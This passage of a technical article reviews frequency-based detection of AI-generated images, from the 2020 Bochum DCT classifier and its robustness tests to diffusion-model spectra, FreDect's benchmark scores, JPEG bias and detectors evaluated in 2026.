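The network has 169,961 parameters, 96% of them in the final layer. A convolutional filter uses the same weights everywhere, but the final layer has separate weights for each position on the 32 × 32 grid. With DCT input, each position corresponds to a fixed block of 4 × 4 neighbouring frequencies. This suits a grid of artifacts that appears at the same frequencies from one image to the next. The network is therefore close to a linear classifier applied to a lightly processed spectrum. The convolutions still matter, since simple networks without them failed to separate the data fully in the group's preliminary experiments.

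The design suits pixels less well because the final layer ties each weight to a place in the picture, while the same bed or window can appear anywhere. The small network's scores on pixels may therefore understate how well a network of similar size designed for pixels could score.

### Training with less data

Frank and colleagues also retrained both networks on 20% of the data, or 100,000 images per collection.

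| Network and input | LSUN | Change | CelebA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu network, pixels | 92.30% | −6.03 | 98.57% | −1.13 |
| Yu network, DCT | 99.39% | −0.22 | 99.58% | −0.33 |
| Small network, pixels | 85.82% | −13.13 | 96.33% | −1.47 |
| Small network, DCT | 99.14% | −0.50 | 98.47% | −0.60 |

On LSUN, both DCT networks did better when trained on a fifth of the data than either pixel network did when trained on all of it. The advantage was much smaller on CelebA, perhaps because portraits resemble one another more than bedrooms do, so that a network needs fewer examples to learn to ignore their content.

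The Yu network also trained faster on DCT coefficients than on pixels, usually converging in about 300 steps instead of about 4,000. This may be the most practical benefit for the large network, whose accuracy on the full data hardly changed.

### Blurred, cropped, compressed and noisy images

Images on social media have usually been through some processing, so the group tested whether the artifacts survive it. They used the LSUN images and the small network, and applied four perturbations:

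- **Blur:** a Gaussian filter 3, 5, 7 or 9 pixels wide.
- **Cropping:** removal of 5–20% of the image along both axes, followed by enlargement to the original size.
- **Compression:** JPEG at a quality setting between 10 and 75.
- **Noise:** random Gaussian noise with a variance between 5 and 20.

In each test, the Bochum researchers gave each image a 50% chance of being altered. They tested networks trained on clean images and networks trained on images altered in the same way.

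| Perturbation | Clean training, pixels | Clean training, DCT | Altered training, pixels | Altered training, DCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 60.56% | 61.42% | 88.23% | 93.61% |
| Cropping | 74.49% | 83.52% | 97.82% | 98.83% |
| Compression | 68.66% | 71.86% | 78.67% | 94.83% |
| Noise | 59.51% | 48.99% | 78.18% | 89.56% |
| Combined | 65.98% | 67.76% | 83.54% | 92.17% |

The scores for clean training look moderate only because about half of the test images were unaltered. If the network was as accurate on those as in the original test, its accuracy on the altered half follows from the overall score $A$ and the original score $c$:

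$$a = 2A - c$$

For the DCT network, $c$ is 99.64%, so its accuracy on altered images was about 23% with blur, 67% with cropping and 44% with compression. The pixel network's accuracy was 22% with blur, 50% with cropping, 38% with compression and 20% with noise. Blur left both networks barely better than guessing, which would be right 20% of the time.

The DCT network's reported accuracy on the noise test, 48.99%, is lower than the test design should allow. Even if the network had misclassified every noisy image, the unaltered half should have given it about 49.8%. Misclassifying every noisy image would also be strange, since a network that assigned them all to one source would still be right 20% of the time. The low score could be because the researchers used the altered data to recalculate the averages for standardising. That would have shifted the coefficients of the unaltered images too,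 and would make the estimates for the other perturbations less certain.

The combined scores are also surprisingly high. Frank and colleagues wrote that they went through the four perturbations in order, applying each with a probability of 50%. If they had done this to every image, only one in sixteen would have stayed clean, and accuracy should have been far lower than with blur alone. Instead, the combined scores for classifiers trained on clean images are close to the average of the four separate scores, which is 65.8% for pixels and 66.4% for the DCT. This suggests that the test used a mixture of images with at most one perturbation each, rather than images with several.

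The effects of the perturbations make sense given how the method prepares its data. Blurring multiplies each frequency by a roughly fixed factor, which the logarithm turns into a fixed shift. The grid of peaks can survive, but with values absent from the clean images used for training. Cropping and enlarging stretches the image and moves the grid of peaks. After a 20% crop, a peak at coefficient 64 moves to about 51, which is three positions away on the network's final grid. Noise adds equal power at all frequencies on average, so it can swamp the high ones, where photographs have little content.

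Training on altered images helped greatly. The retrained DCT network identified at least about 87% of the blurred images, 98% of the cropped ones, 90% of the compressed ones and 79% of the noisy ones. The minimums for the pixel network are 76%, 96%, 57% and 56%. These figures assume that the networks made no mistakes on the unaltered half of the images. The DCT's advantage is therefore largest for compression and noise, provided that the training data include the same kind of damage.

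The comparison leaves out the larger Yu network, which Yu and colleagues had already tested with similar perturbations. They applied each perturbation to every test image in their task with ten ProGANs. On bedrooms, the network's accuracy fell from 97.04% to 11.80% with noise and to 24.73% with compression. Further training on altered images raised it to 95.30% with noise and 92.40% with compression. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a large pixel network can learn to handle noise and compression too. The Bochum result supports the narrower claim that DCT input makes a small network more robust.

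None of these perturbations was meant to evade detection, and Frank and colleagues acknowledged that changes designed to do so can defeat their classifier.

### Generators absent from training

The Bochum group tested each classifier only on images from the generators used to train it. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had tested their pixel network on generators absent from its training data. The source-identification classifiers have no category for an unknown generator, so they must assign its images to one of the five sources in their training data.

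A new generator can cause this problem even if its architecture is not new. Yu and colleagues trained ten ProGANs on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers from which training started. Their network could tell the ten apart, and distinguish them from real photographs, with 99.14% accuracy on CelebA. Frank and colleagues described their task as identifying the architecture behind an image, but for each collection they used only one trained copy of each GAN. Their classifiers may have learned the traces of those particular copies, in which case the scores might not hold even for another ProGAN trained on the same photographs.

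## Newer image generators and later detectors

In the Ruhr-Universität Bochum press release of July 2020, Joel Frank said his team assumed that the artifacts "will always tell us" whether machine learning had produced an image. Two years later, diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, had replaced GANs as the leading generators. In an article for the 2022/23 issue of the university magazine *Rubin*, CASA acknowledged that the frequency approach was already less accurate on diffusion images than on GAN images. Jonas Ricker, a Bochum doctoral student, speculated in the same article that genuine pictures would eventually need a certificate, perhaps a cryptographic one created in the camera.

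### Diffusion models

Ricker and colleagues, including Asja Fischer and Thorsten Holz from the 2020 team, compared five GANs with five diffusion models, all trained on LSUN bedroom photographs at 256 × 256 pixels. The average spectra of the GAN images showed strong artifacts, mostly a regular grid. Four of the diffusion models (DDPM, IDDPM, ADM and PNDM) produced almost none. The fifth, a latent diffusion model (LDM), produced a grid that was fainter but still clearly visible. An LDM removes noise from a compressed version of the image, which a decoder network then enlarges to full size.

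The four clean spectra are awkward for the 2020 explanation, because the networks inside those models also contain upsampling. The difference may lie in the training. A diffusion model learns from photographs mixed with noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the photograph, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over about 1,000 steps. The network predicts the noise from $x_t$, and its loss is the squared error of that prediction. This training uses no discriminator. The LDM's decoder did train against one, and Ricker and colleagues saw its grid as support for the view that discriminators contribute to such artifacts. The comparison can't settle this, since the other four models have no such decoder. Schwarz and colleagues had also found that a pixel-by-pixel loss can leave upsampling artifacts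 in place, so removing the discriminator is probably not the whole explanation.

Diffusion models' images of bedrooms had too little content towards the highest frequencies, whereas those from most of the GANs had too much. Fine detail appears in the last denoising steps, when so little noise remains that it is hard to predict, and the usual training loss gives these steps less weight than the underlying theory prescribes. ADM's spectrum was closest to that of photographs about ten steps before the end, while the image was still visibly noisy. The remaining steps then removed too much high-frequency content. This deficit is not a reliable sign of a diffusion model, because ADM's images of ImageNet subjects had too much high-frequency content.

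The group's linear classifiers, trained on 64 × 64 pixel greyscale crops, were far worse at detecting images from diffusion models than images from GANs. The last column below gives the best result among pixels, Fourier coefficients and DCT coefficients, with both types of coefficients tested with and without the logarithm.

| Generator | Pixels | Log DCT | Best representation |
|---|---|---|---|
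| Five GANs, average | 85.1% | 88.4% | 90.9% |
| DDPM | 51.7% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| IDDPM | 51.6% | 61.7% | 62.1% |
| ADM | 50.1% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| PNDM | 52.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| LDM | 56.6% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Five diffusion models, average | 52.5% | 62.8% | 63.1% |

Using the spectrum instead of pixels helped more with diffusion models than with GANs, but only because a linear classifier performed so poorly on the diffusion models' pixels. For GANs, plain pixels sometimes worked better than the logarithm of the DCT. They did so on both StyleGAN and a variant of StyleGAN2, where they scored 92.4% against 87.6% on the latter. Each crop covers only a sixteenth of the image, so classifiers given the full spectrum might have scored higher.

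Larger networks can learn to recognise diffusion images, but only if they are trained on them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best existing GAN detector that Ricker and colleagues tried caught 99.7% of the GAN images, but only 25.7% of the diffusion images from the same bedroom collection and 2.8% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then retrained the network of Wang and colleagues, which works on pixels and is not the Bochum detector. After training on all five GANs, it caught 26.34% of the diffusion images at 1% false alarms. After training on all five diffusion models, it caught 94.26% of the GAN images. They explain the difference by saying that a network trained on GANs relies on strong, GAN-specific artifacts, while one trained on diffusion images has to find weaker traces that both families share.

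### Spectral peaks in current generators

The LDM was the exception in this comparison, but many later generators adopted its design, so periodic peaks are still common. In October 2025, Mandelli and colleagues showed them in the average spectra of Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL-E 3. Such peaks usually correspond to patterns that repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels. Three doublings inside a network would produce a period of 8.

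To test how well the peaks alone identify generated images, the researchers built a detector with no learned parts. It filters out the coarse content of an image, computes the spectrum and averages the values at the grid positions for a period of 8 or 16 pixels. They set the threshold so that 5% of a separate set of photographs triggered a false alarm. The 8-pixel version caught every image from Flux 1.1 Pro, Leonardo AI and Midjourney, and 98.5% of those from DALL-E 3. It caught only 59.4% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, but the 16-pixel version caught 97.4%. On Starry AI, the 8-pixel version caught 30.4% and the 16-pixel version 23.3%. The paper gives an average of 85.9% for the 8-pixel version, which must be an error, since the eight scores listed for it average 75.8%.

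Many researchers had assumed that deep detectors use the same peaks. Mandelli and colleagues tested this by setting the spectrum to zero at and around each grid position, then converting the result back into an image. The 8-pixel detector lost 83% of its detections on average. Of the five deep detectors that had worked well on the original images, three lost less than 10% on average, whichever grid the researchers removed. A fourth lost 11% with the 8-pixel grid and 26% with the 16-pixel grid. The fifth, a 2022 detector by Corvi and colleagues, lost about half. Most of these networks must therefore rely mainly on other cues. This may be because their training included compressed images, in which periodic peaks are unreliable.

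The peaks are also less informative about an image than the 2020 forecast implied. When the researchers passed real photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the photographs looked almost unchanged but gained the peaks. A peak can therefore show that a decoder has processed an image, even if the scene is real.

### FreDect's scores in later benchmarks

The Bochum detector became a standard baseline under the name FreDect. Later researchers usually train it on images from one generator and test it on many, which is much harder than the original tests. The ProGAN column below comes from *A Sanity Check for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2024), and the Stable Diffusion column comes from *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, 2026). The two benchmarks use different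 images, so the columns are not strictly comparable.

| Test images | Trained on ProGAN | Trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 99.36% | – |
| StyleGAN | 78.02% | – |
| BigGAN | 81.97% | 50.65% |
| Faces from whichfaceisreal.com | 50.75% | – |
| ADM | 63.42% | 50.40% |
| GLIDE | 54.13% | 54.89% |
| VQDM | 77.80% | 49.87% |
| Midjourney | 45.87% | 61.34% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 38.79% | 99.60% |
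| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 39.21% | 99.46% |
| Wukong | 40.30% | 97.13% |
| DALL-E 2 | 34.70% | – |
| Average over the full benchmark | 64.03% (16 sets) | 70.42% (8 sets) |

When trained on ProGAN images, FreDect averaged 78.8% on the eight sets of GAN images and 49.3% on the other eight, which is no better than guessing. When trained on Stable Diffusion images, it averaged 70.42%, but that average was raised by three sets from Stable Diffusion and Wukong, which has a similar architecture. On the other five sets it averaged 53.4%.

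The result for whichfaceisreal.com is the most surprising, because its faces come from StyleGAN, and the linear classifier of Frank and colleagues had separated StyleGAN faces from photographs without error. The grid was still present, but a classifier trained on ProGAN's images did not detect it. FreDect ties its weights to particular frequencies, and the faces have 1,024 pixels on each side instead of ProGAN's 256, so the artifacts may have appeared at different frequencies.

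Accuracy well below 50% needs another explanation, since a detector that had learned nothing useful would score about 50%. Yang and colleagues tried to improve FreDect by adjusting its threshold, using 100 labelled images from each test set. This raised accuracy on Midjourney from 61.34% to 81.67% for the version trained on Stable Diffusion, so that version had ranked many of the images correctly but its original threshold was in the wrong place. For the version trained on ProGAN, the adjustment raised accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DALL-E 2 only to about 50%. On those sets, FreDect tended to give photographs higher fake scores than generated images, and no threshold can correct that.

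Yan and colleagues also assembled Chameleon, a collection of 11,170 generated images that human annotators had mistaken for photographs, along with 14,863 real ones. FreDect's accuracy was 55.62% after training on ProGAN, 56.86% after training on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 57.22% after training on images from eight generators. Across the same three training sets, the share of generated images it detected fell from 13.72% to 1.37% and then to 0.89%. Its accuracy rose because it labelled more images as real, and labelling every image as real would score 57.09%.

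### How file formats distort the scores

A detector can also score well on a benchmark by distinguishing file types instead of real and generated images. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds the DCT coefficients of each block separately. This leaves small jumps in brightness at the block edges, which repeat every eight pixels and add energy at the same frequencies as three doublings of resolution in a generator. JPEG compression can therefore hide a generator's peaks or add peaks to a real photograph. Mandelli and colleagues avoided the problem by using only uncompressed images, so they left out Adobe Firefly and Freepik, whose images came as JPEGs.

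Suppose every photograph in a dataset is a JPEG and every generated image is uncompressed. A detector that looks only for traces of compression will score 100% without learning anything about generators. If someone saves all the images as JPEGs, the detector will classify every one as a photograph and score 50%. A spectrum classifier trained on such data could even learn the reverse of the Bochum rule and treat peaks as evidence that an image is real.

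Some benchmark results seem to reflect this kind of bias. When Yan and colleagues compressed all the test images at JPEG quality 95, which causes little visible change, the accuracy of a detector called LGrad fell from 75.34% to 51.55%. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the same compression raised FreDect's accuracy from 64.03% to 69.16%, or from 68.88% to 77.92% with an adjusted threshold. Compression destroys fine detail, so it should make detection harder, but it also gives real and generated images the same final processing step. Neither result proves that bias was the cause, because LGrad may simply depend on very fragile detail, and strong blurring also raised FreDect's accuracy, to 69.64%. The blurring result suggests that high frequencies had been misleading FreDect, but it doesn't show why.

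Image size can mislead a detector in the same way, because resizing also leaves periodic traces. Even the July 2026 benchmark *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports different average sizes for real images (512 × 512 pixels) and generated ones (777 × 774).

### Later detectors based on frequency or upsampling

Several later detectors adapted part of the Bochum idea. SynthBuster (2023) extended the approach to diffusion models by giving a classifier measurements of the spectral peaks. FreqNet (2024) has layers that learn in frequency space, whereas the Bochum classifiers used a spectrum computed beforehand. NPR, also from 2024, looks for traces of upsampling in the relations between neighbouring pixels, without using a spectrum. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) uses the spectrum only to guide a pixel-based network during training, then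 discards the spectral component.

SynthBuster, FreqNet and NPR all have weaknesses. SynthBuster raised so many false alarms on real photographs that Mandelli and colleagues dropped it from their comparison. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) retrained FreqNet and NPR on 144,000 images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. On faces from whichfaceisreal.com, FreqNet caught 89.3% of the generated images but also flagged 69.8% of the real ones. NPR flagged only 4.7% of the real faces but caught just 7.9% of the generated ones. FreqNet caught 0.3% of face swaps made with BlendFace, and NPR caught none.

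The 2026 method relies on a small rise at the very end of the averaged spectrum, where that of a photograph keeps falling. The paper attributes this rise to a network's nonlinear functions, which add high frequencies. Squaring a wave, for example, doubles its frequency:

$$\cos^2(kt) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2kt)$$

A network repeats such operations across its layers, which can shift energy towards the highest frequencies. When the researchers removed the nonlinear functions from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, the rise almost disappeared. This supports their account, but the derivation leaves out upsampling, so it cannot show how much upsampling contributes.

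The finished detector averaged 97.0% on nine benchmarks, compared with 94.2% for the same network without spectral information. Most of its accuracy therefore comes from a large pretrained image network and the choice of training data. The training data consists of photographs and their reconstructions, so the two classes hardly differ in content and the network has fewer irrelevant differences to learn.

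### Detection in 2026

DailyBench tests 17 detectors on seven recent generators, including FLUX.2, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2. FreDect, the Bochum method, is not among the detectors. With the weights their developers had released, several detectors that reach 91–96% on GenImage, an older benchmark, scored between 52% and 79% on DailyBench. FPD, which Jiang and colleagues designed themselves, had the best average, 79.79%. NPR, a method built around upsampling, came fifth with a respectable 67.52%, but it wrongly flagged almost 40% of the photographs, too many for screening ordinary pictures.

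Images from Nano Banana 2 were especially hard to detect. FPD identified 33.0% of them, and DINO-Det, the second-best detector overall, identified 29.4%. These figures are less certain than the others because the sets of images from commercial generators are small.

Newer training data helped a great deal. Jiang and colleagues retrained 14 of the detectors on photographs and images from a single modern generator, Qwen-Image:

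| Detector | Released weights | Retrained on Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|
| FPD | 79.79% | 95.99% |
| LTD | 56.04% | 92.77% |
| DINO-Det | 76.50% | 92.58% |
| NPR | 67.52% | 89.04% |
| UniFD | 49.78% | 78.95% |

The released versions therefore scored low largely because their training data was outdated, and modern images still contain traces that detectors can learn. JPEG compression damages some of these traces, and at quality 50 it reduced the retrained NPR's score to 67.75% and FPD's to 88.73%.

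Retraining helped much less with images that AI had only partly changed. In a second test, Jiang and colleagues used image models to remove or replace objects in real photographs, or to fill in a rectangle. Before retraining, the best detector, PROBE, averaged 70.78% accuracy, counting real and edited images equally. After retraining on fully generated images, no detector exceeded 63.21%. The hardest edits to detect came from FLUX-Fill, which regenerates a chosen region. On each set of FLUX-Fill edits, 15 of the 17 detectors with released weights scored between 45% and 55%.
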